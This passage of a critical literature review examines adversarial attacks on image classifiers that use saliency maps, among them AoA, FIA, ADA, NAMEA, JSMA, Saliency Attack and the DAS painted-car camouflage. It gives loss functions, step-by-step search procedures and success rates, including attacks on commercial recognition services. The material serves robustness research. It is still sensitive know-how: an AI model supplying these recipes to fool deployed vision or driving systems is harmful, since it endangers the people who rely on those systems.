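| CW (gap between class scores) | 66.6% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| Suppress | 66.8% | 54.8% | 43.9% | 33.0% | 48.3% |
| Distract | 67.1% | 55.5% | 45.4% | 31.0% | 48.2% |
| Boundary | 50.2% | 44.0% | 34.1% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
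| Log-boundary | 74.9% | 59.2% | 50.1% | 36.3% | 54.1% |
| Full AoA | 78.7% | 63.9% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 57.4% |

Most of the individual figures varied by 2 to 5 points between runs, so differences of a point or two mean nothing.

The distract loss beats PGD by almost 9 points on ResNet152 but gains nothing on DenseNet121, the network that these images fool most easily. Its mean is the same as that of the suppress loss, which dims the true-class map regardless of location. If moving the heat were what fools other networks, the distract loss should have the higher mean. The log-boundary loss, which has no location term, gains about twice as much over PGD as either of them.

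This suggests that AoA works mainly by weakening the correct class relative to its rival, but the table doesn't quite establish that. The plain boundary loss also compares the correct class with its rival, yet it does worse than PGD on every target. The CW loss (after Carlini and Wagner) makes a similar comparison using class scores instead of maps, and does about as well as PGD. So comparing the two classes isn't enough by itself, and the logarithm seems to matter a good deal. The table doesn't include a loss that uses the log ratio of the two class scores or probabilities, without a map. If that loss transferred as well as the log-boundary loss, the map would be unnecessary.

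A loss on the saliency map's total may be little more than a loss on the class score, because the values in a map add up to that score in the original form of relevance propagation. This equality doesn't hold exactly here, since SGLRP starts from the gradient of the softmax and AoA adds up absolute values.

The attack can still move the heat on the saliency map. Chen and colleagues show a salamander image whose map scatters after the attack, and every network they tried mislabels the image. But they don't report how far the maps moved under each loss, so readers can't check from their results whether the images with the most displaced maps transferred best.

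Other changes to the attack help as much as the attention loss. One is scale invariance, an existing trick in which the attacker computes the gradient on several darkened copies of the image. PGD with scale invariance fools ResNet152 on 66.1% of images and Inception v3 on 53.0%, while AoA without it fools them on 63.4% and 52.2%. Combining AoA with scale invariance raises these rates to 78.8% and 66.1%.

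The choice of surrogate matters even more than the attention loss. Plain PGD built on VGG19 beats AoA built on ResNet50 on five of the six other networks that Chen and colleagues tested with both surrogates (63.9% against 39.6% on NASNetLarge, for example), and ties on ResNet152. AoA still improves on PGD with every surrogate they tried.

### DAmageNet

Chen and colleagues used the strongest combination, AoA with scale invariance on VGG19, to alter all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They published the altered images as DAmageNet, a dataset for testing other classifiers. The average RMSE is 7.23, and they report that people have no trouble recognising the objects.

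All 13 undefended networks in their test, including VGG19, mislabelled more than 85% of the attacked images. The attack caused most of these errors. ResNet152's error rate rose from 28.7% on the original images to 86.8%, and NASNetLarge's from 17.8% to 86.3%. Five networks trained on adversarial images still mislabelled between 70.7% and 82.2%. Compressing the images or adding randomness before classification hardly helped.

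The error rate of one network, a ResNeXt-101 with blocks that remove noise from its feature maps, rose only from 32.2% to 35.4%. This is an exception to the paper's claim that the dataset is universal. It also raises a question about the theory behind AoA, because this network presumably recognizes a salamander from the same part of the picture as the others do. Chen and colleagues did not publish its saliency maps, so this is a guess, but if it's correct, relying on the same region does not make a network vulnerable to the same perturbation. All of the networks were convolutional, so the 2020 results don't show whether DAmageNet fools vision transformers.

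### Do different networks attend to the same regions?

AoA depends on the hypothesis that different classifiers produce similar saliency maps for the same image. Chen and colleagues support it with three photographs for which VGG19, Inception v3 and DenseNet121 produce maps that look alike, although their architectures differ. They argue that networks with the same task rely on the same objects, so their maps coincide. A perturbation that ruins the surrogate's map must damage the features behind it, and other networks fail too because they use the same features.

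The inference from shared regions to shared features is weak, because a saliency map shows where the evidence lies but not what it consists of. Two networks might both rely on a dog's head, one on its outline and the other on the texture of its fur, and a perturbation that ruins the texture could leave the outline intact.

Even if two networks have similar saliency maps for the original image, their maps may differ after the attack. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023) compares Grad-CAM maps of the same adversarial images on the surrogate and target networks, and attributes the limited transfer to differences between these maps. The paper's own attack, BSR, doesn't use a map in its loss. It cuts the image into blocks, shuffles and rotates them, and averages the gradient over many such versions. The aim is for the perturbation to affect the maps of different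 networks in the same way.

Several later attacks also target evidence that classifiers share, but they rely less and less directly on the saliency map. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) introduced the attention-guided transfer attack (ATA) in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, published in the same year as AoA. They attribute weak transfer to overfitting, in which a perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that no other network has. ATA therefore uses the surrogate's attention to direct the attack at features that diverse architectures probably share. It keeps the ordinary classification loss and adds a term that pushes the saliency map away from that of the original image.

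*Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) describes both AoA and ATA as attacks that maximise the difference between the adversarial map and the original one. This is fair for ATA and for the distract loss, but the final AoA loss contains no such difference, so the description makes AoA sound more like distraction than it is.

In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Wang, Guo and colleagues introduce the feature importance-aware attack (FIA), which disrupts features in a middle layer of the surrogate. They argue that a classifier learns any signal that raises its accuracy, including faint "noisy" patterns peculiar to that network. An attack that distorts all features equally therefore uses much of its allowed perturbation on patterns that the target doesn't use.

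To find the features worth attacking, the attacker makes many copies of the original image and blanks out random pixels in each. For every copy, the attacker computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the feature maps $f_k$ of layer $k$, and then adds up these gradients and normalises the sum. Random blanking changes fine detail but leaves the object's shape and general texture, so gradients that belong to the object should survive the summation while the others cancel. The result is a fixed set of weights $\bar\Delta$, and the attack lowers

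$$L(x^{\text{adv}}) = \sum \bar\Delta \odot f_k(x^{\text{adv}}).$$

If one feature has weight 0.5 and value 6, and another has weight −0.3 and value 2, their weighted sum is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. An attack that lowers the first value to 2 and raises the second to 5 changes the sum to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. It has weakened a feature that supported the correct class and strengthened one that counted against it.

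FIA resembles Grad-CAM in that both multiply feature maps by gradients of a class score. But FIA sums the products over the whole layer, so moving a response between two positions with the same weight doesn't change the loss. FIA attacks the evidence for the correct class wherever it is. Wang, Guo and colleagues show an example where the saliency maps of both the surrogate and the target shift from the object to trivial areas, but it is a single selected image.

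There is better evidence that the weights themselves help. An earlier attack, NRDM, distorts the features of a middle layer as much as possible without weighting them. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, NRDM fooled ResNet-152 on 31.8% of images and VGG-16 on 38.5%, while FIA fooled them on 64.9% and 71.4%. Knowing which features support the correct class, and in which direction to push them, clearly makes the attack more effective against other classifiers.

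*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) refines the same method with neuron attribution, which estimates how much each neuron in a layer contributes to the output. It multiplies the neuron's relative activation by a gradient accumulated along a path of images, instead of one taken at a single image. The attack, NAA, minimises the weighted sum of these contributions. It treats positive and negative contributions separately, with a parameter that sets the balance between them, because cutting a large positive contribution may help the attack more than enlarging a small negative one. Again, the loss does not refer to position.

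The Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA) goes back to moving the map. Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022), in *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, trained a second neural network, a generator, to produce the perturbation from the image and a random code $z$. They define attention $A$ as the last layer's feature maps multiplied by their Grad-CAM weights for the correct class, and rescale each map so that the generator cannot concentrate on a few strong ones. The generator learns to maximise

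$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{attn}} \|A(x_z^{\text{adv}}) - A(x)\|_2 + \lambda_{\text{div}} \frac{\|A(x_{z_1}^{\text{adv}}) - A(x_{z_2}^{\text{adv}})\|}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second moves attention away from the original pattern. The third makes two different codes disturb attention in different ways, to keep the generator from converging on a single perturbation that happens to suit the surrogate.

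With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a limit of 16 levels, ADA fooled VGG16 on 95.2% of images and FIA on 85.6%. On Inception v3 itself, ADA did slightly worse than FIA, at 96.1% against 98.5%. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ADA overfits less.

Kim and colleagues' most useful result for the distraction hypothesis comes from varying the weight of the attention term. Moving the map helped the attack transfer up to a point, and transfer was best at $\lambda_{\text{attn}} = 10$. With a larger weight, success fell on every network, including the surrogate. They explain that too much emphasis on attention gets in the way of changing the prediction, which would be strange if moving the map were what causes the wrong label.

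### An attack on the regions that networks ignore

The hypothesis of shared attention came from comparisons among convolutional networks. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume nearly the opposite for networks of different types. They hold that convolutional networks focus on many of the same regions but vision transformers focus elsewhere, so the regions one type ignores are probably those the other uses.

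They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images by putting random noise over the regions that ResNet-18 attends to. As they covered more, accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks but by less than 10% for vision transformers. The result fits their assumption, but it would also fit if transformers cope better with noise over any part of the image. Covering random regions of the same total size would help to separate the two explanations, and so would the reverse experiment, which would cover regions taken from a transformer's map and test a convolutional network. Their comparison of maps complicates the interpretation a little further, because the attention of both types of network overlapped a great deal once the noise was in place, which surprised them.

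Their attack, NAMEA, uses four surrogates, two of each type. Each of its ten rounds has two stages, and each stage takes 16 small steps, every one on a surrogate picked at random. The first stage is an ordinary attack on the whole image. In the second stage, the attacker computes the surrogate's Grad-CAM map, fills every pixel with a map value of at least 0.6 with noise, and attacks what is left. The attacker then adds the two final gradients together, after removing the part of the second one that falls inside the covered region. NAMEA uses the maps to sort the gradients by region and has no term that moves them. (Choosing a region to perturb is another use of saliency maps that doesn't require the map in the loss.)

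NAMEA fooled nine vision transformers on an average of 46.7% of images and eight convolutional networks on 51.0%, using a basic iterative method as its base attack and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The best competing ensemble attack reached 32.9% and 42.3%. With a stronger base attack, NAMEA's lead over the best competitor shrank to about 5 points, with 77.5% against 72.1% on the transformers and 83.7% against 78.5% on the convolutional networks. On the commercial image recognition services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu, NAMEA succeeded on 55, 53 and 64 of 100 images, and the runner-up on 52, 48 and 61. With so few images, those differences could easily be chance.

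The stage that works on ignored regions contributes to the attack. When Zou and colleagues removed it, average success fell by 9.2 points, slightly more than when they removed the ordinary stage (7.4 points). They also tried attended regions and random patches in place of the ignored regions, and both did worse. However, these two variants also left out the final masking of the gradient, so the choice of region was not the only difference.

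These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of shared attention, in which the attended regions should hold nearly everything that transfers. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which networks of the same type share more attended regions than networks of different types. They are still not evidence that transformers attend to the background, because a Grad-CAM threshold of 0.6 leaves out much of the object, and the "non-attention" region may well include the animal's legs and tail.

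### The 2026 benchmark

All of these attacks beat their chosen competitors in the papers that introduced them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and, usually, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They found that a number of published methods fail to beat older baselines, and they suspect that the original comparisons were unfair. The table gives some of the success rates they measured on two convolutional networks and one vision transformer.

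| Attack | What it changes | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Classification loss | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | The same, with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| DIM | The same, on resized and padded copies | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| FIA | Features weighted by importance | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% |
| NAA | Contributions of neurons | 61.6% | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| BFA | Weighted features, with weights taken during the attack | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |
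| ADA | Attention, through a generator | 89.4% | 75.9% | 18.1% |
| LTP | Distance between feature maps, through a generator | 99.8% | 98.8% | 53.5% |
| BSR | Shuffled and rotated blocks | 96.8% | 90.8% | 54.3% |
| OPS | Random transformations and perturbations | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

Momentum means that each step also carries over part of the previous gradients. Most of the attacks that replace the classification loss run on top of MI-FGSM, so it is their natural baseline. FIA does better than MI-FGSM on VGG-16, but barely better on Inception v3 and slightly worse on the vision transformer. DIM, which only resizes and pads the image before each gradient is computed, matches FIA on VGG-16 and fools the transformer more than twice as often. ATA, the attack in the benchmark most similar to AoA, fooled VGG-16 on only about 35% of images, roughly the same as I-FGSM.

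These figures are much lower than those Wang, Guo and colleagues published for FIA in 2021, when it carried over from ResNet-152 to Inception v3 on 85.3% of images. The benchmark shows that the advantage depends heavily on the setting, but not that the original numbers were wrong, since the surrogate is different and the choice of layer may matter too.

Weighting features can still help an attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues call FIA's weights crucial and note that better weights have brought large gains. BFA, the best attack in this group, recomputes the weights from intermediate images during the attack to weaken features specific to the surrogate and strengthen shared ones. That fits the part of the hypothesis that says networks share evidence, but the part about the map fits the results less well. Among the attacks that train a generator, LTP uses no saliency map and only pushes the feature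 maps as far from the original as it can. It beats ADA on all three networks, by 35 points on the transformer.

The benchmark tested other attacks with altered losses and other ensemble attacks, but not AoA or NAMEA, so the evidence for their advantages still comes from the comparisons in their own papers. It did test NAMEA's two main competitors, using four convolutional surrogates. They averaged 67.1% and 65.3% over all networks and defences, while simply combining the surrogates' outputs averaged 66.8%. NAMEA's wide margin over those two may therefore be less impressive than it sounds, at least when all the surrogates are of one type.

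## How do saliency maps tell an attacker where to perturb?

A saliency map can guide an attack without appearing in its loss. The attacker uses the map to choose which pixels to change, then uses an ordinary attack method to change the label. Changing fewer pixels may make the attack harder to see, and it leaves a black-box attacker with fewer places to try. IAP uses a saliency map to place a nearly invisible patch, and some attacks on vision-language models also use maps to select regions.

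The best place to perturb also matters for the distraction hypothesis. If attacks work best on the object, they may only be destroying evidence for the correct label, without drawing the network's attention elsewhere. Distraction is more plausible if attacks work just as well on the background, with the object left intact.

### One pixel at a time

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. It is a targeted white-box attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible. The Jacobian is a table that gives the derivative of every class output $F_j$ with respect to every pixel $x_i$. For a target class $t$, the attacker needs two numbers per pixel, one for the target and one for all the other classes together:

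$$a_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The score for raising pixel $i$ is

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0, \\ a_i \, |b_i| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, the first line rejects any pixel that would lower the target class or raise the other classes overall. Take three pixels:

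| Pixel | Target class, $a_i$ | All other classes, $b_i$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.04 |

The attacker changes pixel 1. Increasing pixel 2 would raise the target class's output the most, but it would also raise the output of the other classes, so the rule excludes it. This is slightly wasteful, because a small increase in pixel 2 would still widen the gap between the target and the rest at a rate of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for each of the other two pixels. Pixel 1 ranks above pixel 3 only because the rule multiplies each pixel's two effects, and when the total is the same, the product is larger if the effects are closer in size.

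This example has to use the derivatives of the class scores before the softmax. Probabilities always add up to 1, so if we used their derivatives, $b_i$ would equal $-a_i$ for every pixel and add no information.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) summarises the rest of the attack, a greedy loop. The attacker computes the scores, changes the highest-scoring pixels, and recomputes the scores for the new image. The loop ends when the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

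Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early convolutional network for handwritten digits. JSMA made LeNet output the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784 in each image. Each attack took less than a second.

Photographs are much harder for JSMA than digits. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) describes a more effective version that scores pixels in pairs. A digit image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but a 224 × 224 colour image has over 11 billion pairs of input values. *Adversarial Examples* describes the computation needed for large images as an important limitation. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) describes later variants, including one that doesn't need a target class.

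JSMA's saliency map shows an attacker which pixels to change and whether to increase or decrease their values. It differs considerably from the maps people use to explain a prediction. The input-gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues covers one class and discards the gradient's sign, whereas JSMA keeps the sign and compares each pixel's effect on the target class with its effect on the other classes. A pixel can score highly without lying on the object.

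FineFool (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) steers the perturbation towards the object. It builds an attention map from the network's early feature maps, where outlines are prominent, and multiplies the gradient by this map at every step, so that the perturbation follows the object's contour. The improvement over Carlini and Wagner's attack was small. On Inception v3, both attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images, and the Euclidean length of the perturbation was 32.1 for FineFool and 33.0 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On Inception-ResNet v2, the lengths were practically equal. Chen, Zheng and colleagues did not run FineFool without the map, so even the small improvement may have another cause.

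### Finding the region without access to the model

JSMA and FineFool both need the network's gradients. A black-box attacker lacks these but could take a saliency map from a surrogate model. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Attack*, cite two earlier attacks that did so. They object that the map is useful only if the surrogate resembles the target, and that building such a surrogate requires knowledge of the target's training data.

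One attack chooses the region to perturb with a salient object detector, a separate network that outlines whatever stands out in a photograph. The detector gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the region includes every pixel with a value of at least 0.1. The attacker can find this region without querying the classifier.

The resulting mask depends only on the photograph. It would be the same for any classifier and any class, so it is not a saliency map of the classifier. Dai and colleagues justify using it with examples in which the bright pixels of the input gradient fall roughly inside the mask. This overlap is plausible for a photograph of one large dog, but less so for an image that the network recognises partly from its background.

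Inside the mask, the attack changes each pixel value by $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ or nothing, with $\epsilon$ at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 13 brightness levels. The search runs from coarse to fine:

1. Resize the image to 256 × 256 and divide it into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, keeping only the parts inside the mask.
2. For each block, submit one image with $\epsilon$ added to the block and one with $\epsilon$ subtracted. Note which sign does more to reduce the correct class's lead over its closest rival.
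3. Apply the change to the block with the largest effect, if it improves on the best result so far. Divide that block into four and test whether reversing the sign in any quarter helps.
4. Continue down to single pixels, or until no smaller block helps, and then return to the next-best block.
5. If the label still hasn't changed, start another round with initial blocks half as wide.

Suppose the correct class leads by 3.0. Adding $\epsilon$ to a block over the dog's ear cuts the lead to 2.5, while subtracting it cuts the lead only to 2.8, so the attacker adds it. Reversing the sign in one quarter of the block then cuts the lead to 2.3, so the attacker keeps that change. The attack stops when the lead disappears or the queries run out. It needs the class scores, so a service that returns only a label would defeat this version.

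Dai and colleagues compared the attack with four earlier black-box attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with Inception v3 as the target. They also ran two of the earlier attacks inside the same mask. To measure visibility they used most apparent distortion (MAD), an image-quality index that had matched human judgements well in earlier work. They treated a MAD of 30 or less as basically imperceptible, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. These are the results with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

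| Attack | Label changed | Label changed with MAD ≤ 30 | Pixels changed | Mean MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100.0% | 30.2% | 99.7% | 71.6 |
| TVDBA | 96.9% | 23.7% | 19.8% | 37.9 |
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100.0% | 53.0 |
| Parsimonious, inside the mask | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% | 45.4 |
| Square | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 57.7 |
| Square, inside the mask | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 38.7 |
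| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% | 12.6 |

Saliency Attack changes the label less often than the other attacks, but it is by far the best at changing it without visible damage. It alters 3.4% of the pixels, about the area of nine of its initial blocks. It was also harder to detect with Feature Squeezing, a defence that flags an image if smoothing it or reducing its colours substantially changes the prediction. The defence caught 21.2% of Saliency Attack's images, compared with 26.1% to 64.5% for the other attacks.

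Saliency Attack needs many more queries than Square Attack. Square Attack needs only tens on average, according to Dai and colleagues, whereas Saliency Attack averaged 1,958 in a separate test on 1,000 images. With a limit of 3,000 queries, Saliency Attack changed the label of 84.3% of images and Square Attack 98.3%.

### How much does the mask contribute?

The table suggests that the mask is not the main reason for these results. Adding it to Square Attack raised the rate of inconspicuous success from 2.4% to 22.8%, still far below 85.8%, and adding it to Parsimonious Attack lowered the rate slightly. The separate test on 1,000 images is clearer evidence, because only the region varied while the search procedure stayed the same.

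| Region searched | Mean queries | Label changed | Label changed with MAD ≤ 30 | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 1,958 | 93.6% | 86.2% | 3.8% |
| Everything else | 3,128 | 78.2% | 57.0% | 6.5% |
| Whole image | 2,563 | 95.5% | 79.6% | 4.2% |

Without the mask, the search still succeeded inconspicuously on 79.6% of images, so most of the advantage over older attacks comes from the search. Adding the mask raises that rate by 6.6 percentage points and cuts the number of queries by about a quarter.

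Dai and colleagues also observe that the search produced the same or nearly the same perturbations with and without the mask. This seems to me the best evidence in the paper that the object is the most sensitive place, because the search without the mask still perturbed the object with no information about where it was. They don't say how many images this held for.

The search outside the mask changed the label of 78.2% of the images without altering the object's pixels. This matters for the distraction hypothesis because it shows that an attack doesn't have to touch the object to cause a misclassification. The changes were larger and easier to see, which fits a network that relies on the background, but less than on the object. Perturbing the background might also affect features on the object, since the filters in deep layers cover large parts of the image.

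Two other studies also found that the object is the better target. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) separated foreground from background with a segmentation program and searched each for a single pixel that would change the label. They found such pixels in both, but the foreground was far more vulnerable. Their test has the advantage of giving the attacker the same one-pixel limit in both regions.

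In *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2024), targeted attacks with DenseNet121 as the surrogate fooled ResNet50 84.4% of the time when the method drew its auxiliary images from the salient region, 62.9% when from the whole image, and 42.3% when from outside that region. The method uses the salient region to compute the perturbation but doesn't confine the perturbation to it. All 1,600 attacks used copies of one image, which reduces random variation between runs but leaves unknown how the result would vary between photographs.

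### What a random region would show

Comparing attacks on the object with attacks on the background doesn't isolate the effect of saliency, because the two regions usually also differ in area and texture, and the object tends to be near the centre. Attacking a random region with the same area and a similar shape as the salient one would help separate the effect of the map from the effect of confining the attack to part of the image.

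In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the gain from perturbing a region is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose the object covers 35% of the image and has weights of size 3, while the background has weights of size 1. The object then yields 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 per unit of $\epsilon$, and the background yields 0.65. A random region covering 35% of the image yields 0.35 × 1.70 = 0.60 on average, so using the map to choose the object instead raises the gain by about 75%. If all the weights were of size 1, the object and the random region would both yield 0.35, and the background would yield 0.65 only because it is larger.

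In Dai and colleagues' test, attacks on the background did worse than attacks on the salient region, even though the background offered more area to perturb. Their masked attacks changed about 35% of the pixels and filled nearly the whole mask, so the background was probably almost twice as large as the salient region. But a larger region also takes more queries to search, and without a random region of equal size for comparison, we can't tell how much of the mask's benefit comes from having fewer blocks to test.

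Neither Dai and colleagues nor *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples* included such a region. Zou, Liu and colleagues tried random patches in their ensemble attack, but these were not a clean control either.

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a tool for testing driver assistance systems that can use a saliency map to choose where to perturb. The tool alters camera images in a driving simulator and records whether the car leaves its lane or crashes. It can compute a Grad-CAM map, resize it to the image and turn it into a mask. The tester can keep all pixels above a threshold, the top few per cent (lane markings or vehicles, for instance), the bottom few per cent (sky or trees), or the same number of pixels chosen at random. The tool then applies noise, blur, brightness changes or another of its 38 static effects only inside the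 mask. It can also make raindrops appear at salient places on the lens and drift out of view.

No optimiser shapes these effects to cause an error, so they are not adversarial in the usual sense. That would make them a fairly clean test of location, since the same blur could be applied to high-saliency, low-saliency and random regions. Leonhard and colleagues report no such comparison. In their large experiment, with 2,450 simulated drives, they rank the types of perturbation by how much each disturbs a driving network, but they don't break the results down by region.

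The random option would also need care, because pixels chosen one by one are scattered over the image, whereas a Grad-CAM mask consists of a few large patches. The tool also removes small scattered areas from its masks, which could delete much of a random one. Moving the Grad-CAM mask to a random position would be a better control because it would preserve the mask's area and shape.

### Putting the attack in the background

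Some attackers avoid the object because people look at it. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, argue that a visible change to the background arouses less suspicion than one to the foreground. Their dual-perturbation attack therefore has two budgets, a small one $\epsilon_F$ for the foreground and a large one $\epsilon_B$ for the background. With masks $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ for the two regions, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

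$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta, y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta \odot \mathcal{F}\| \le \epsilon_F, \;\; \|\delta \odot \mathcal{B}\| \le \epsilon_B.$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary classification loss. DeepGaze II predicts where people look as a probability distribution over the image's pixels, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the share that falls on the foreground. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping the background inconspicuous. For photographs, the attacker also uses DeepGaze II to choose which pixels count as foreground. The attacker optimises with PGD, updating and projecting the two regions separately and merging them after each step.

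Using ten ImageNet classes, Tong and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet34 that they had trained on PGD images to make it robust. A foreground budget of 2 and a background budget of 20, both in Euclidean length, reduced the network's accuracy to below 10%. The predicted share of gaze on the foreground usually stayed above 0.9. Moderate values of $\lambda$ kept the background inconspicuous without weakening the attack much. The test set had only 100 images, but the effect is too large to depend on a few of them.

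This does not mean that the background is the better place to attack, because the background budget was ten times the foreground budget. The attacker could also still use every perturbation that ordinary PGD with a budget of 2 allows, so the new attack had to be at least as strong in principle. Another experiment in the paper used budgets of 4 brightness levels for the foreground and 20 for the background. In the linear example, those budgets yield 4 × 1.05 = 4.2 for the object and 20 × 0.65 = 13 for the background, so the larger budget more than makes up for the background's lower sensitivity.

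Dai and colleagues and Tong and colleagues can give opposite advice about hiding an attack because changing the object and changing the background each have an advantage. Changes to the object can be small because the network is sensitive there, while changes to the background have to be larger but people are less likely to pay attention to them. Which is harder to notice probably depends on the picture. The two groups also measured different things. MAD estimates how visible a distortion is, while DeepGaze II predicts where someone will look.

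When Tong and colleagues added dual-perturbation images to the training, accuracy under the attack improved by up to 40%. In the examples they show, the input gradients of the network trained this way also had sharper object edges and less noise in the background. They infer that this network depends less on the background. If so, the earlier network was vulnerable partly because it relied on the background.

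*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* goes further and adds a new object, the carrier, to the background. An image generator builds the scene, and the gradient of a classifier (ResNet-50) steers the generator towards an image with the target label. Nothing confines this steering to the carrier. Instead, the method divides the whole gradient by its overall size, so a strong gradient at the carrier leaves less of the total for the main subject. If $g_S$, $g_C$ and $g_R$ are the parts of the gradient for the subject, the carrier and the rest, the subject's update is proportional to

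$$\frac{\|g_S\|}{\sqrt{\|g_S\|^2 + \|g_C\|^2 + \|g_R\|^2}}.$$

If the gradient sizes are 3 for the subject and 4 for the rest, the subject's value is 3/5 = 0.60 without a carrier. Adding a carrier of size 12 reduces it to 3/13 = 0.23, so the subject still changes, but less. This calculation assumes that the carrier doesn't affect the other two gradients, which may not be true in a real image.

The paper tested 600 combinations of subject and target label. In one version of the attack, the generator makes a new background and pastes the subject onto it. In another, it repaints the original background around the subject. The last column gives an image-comparison network's score for how similar the subject is before and after the attack, where 1 means no difference.

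| Background | Carrier | ResNet-50 gives the target label | Other networks have it in their top five | Subject similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 93.3% | 2.2% | 0.953 |
| New | Object of another class | 96.5% | 7.2% | 0.986 |
| New | Object of the target class | 98.0% | 34.2% | 0.985 |
| Repainted | Object of another class | 95.0% | 3.0% | 0.980 |
| Repainted | Object of the target class | 99.7% | 52.1% | 0.981 |

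The carrier protects the subject. With stronger steering, every version compared fooled ResNet-50 on all the images, but the subject's similarity was 0.793 without a carrier and 0.981 with a repainted background and a target-class carrier. Annotators still chose the subject as the main content in almost all of the 5,400 attacked images.

The improvement in transfer is not very impressive, because it is by far the largest when the carrier belongs to the target class, so the picture really does contain the target. If a photograph shows a dog with a school bus behind it, a network that lists "school bus" among its top five labels has hardly made a mistake. For the table's ordinary carriers from non-target classes, transfer was at most 7.2%. Giving such a carrier some of the target's visual features raised transfer to 15.2% with a new background, but made almost no difference with a repainted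 background, where the generator didn't consistently produce those features.

A further test replaced the carrier with white in attacks that had used the new-background version. Of 1,130 images that ResNet-50 had given the target label, 597 (52.8%) lost it. Because this test changes the image itself, it is better evidence than a heat map that the carrier matters. But the other 533 images kept the target label, so what remained of them was enough to support it. Some of the 597 attacks might also fail if any other large part of the image changed, and whitening an equally large area elsewhere would help to check this.

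## Can a painted object distract a classifier in the physical world?

An attacker who paints a car has less control over the image than one who edits a photograph. The same paint has to work from every angle and distance and in changing light, and printing alters its colours. The best-known physical attack based on disturbing a saliency map is the Dual Attention Suppression attack (DAS), which Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021. "Dual" refers to the classifier's attention, meaning its saliency map, and the attention of people who might notice the paint. *Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) restates the method, adds a term to its loss and tests both versions on more networks.

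### From paint to attention map

DAS starts with a 3D model of a car, which has a mesh $M$ for its shape and a texture $T$ for its surface colours. A renderer $R$ draws the car under conditions $e$, such as the camera position, to give the image $I = R((M, T), e)$. The renderer is differentiable, so the attacker can backpropagate a loss through the classifier and the renderer to the texture. The attack changes only the texture and optimises a single one over thousands of views.

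For each image, the attacker computes the true-class map on a surrogate, ResNet-50, using a close relative of Grad-CAM. A flood fill, the method behind the paint-bucket tool in drawing programs, then splits the hot area into connected regions. It starts at a pixel above a chosen threshold, adds any neighbour above, below, left or right that also exceeds the threshold, and continues until the region stops growing. For $K$ regions, the distraction loss is

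$$L_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \frac{G_k}{N - N_k},$$

where $G_k$ is the total heat in region $k$, $N_k$ is its number of pixels and $N$ is the number of pixels in the whole map. The attacker tries to make $L_d$ small.

If a map of 100 pixels has one hot region of 20 pixels, whose pixels each have the value 0.9, the region's heat is 18 and the loss is 18/80 = 0.225. If the same heat is split into four separate regions of 5 pixels, each contributes 4.5/95 = 0.047, and the loss is their average, 0.047. The loss falls by almost four fifths although the total heat is unchanged.

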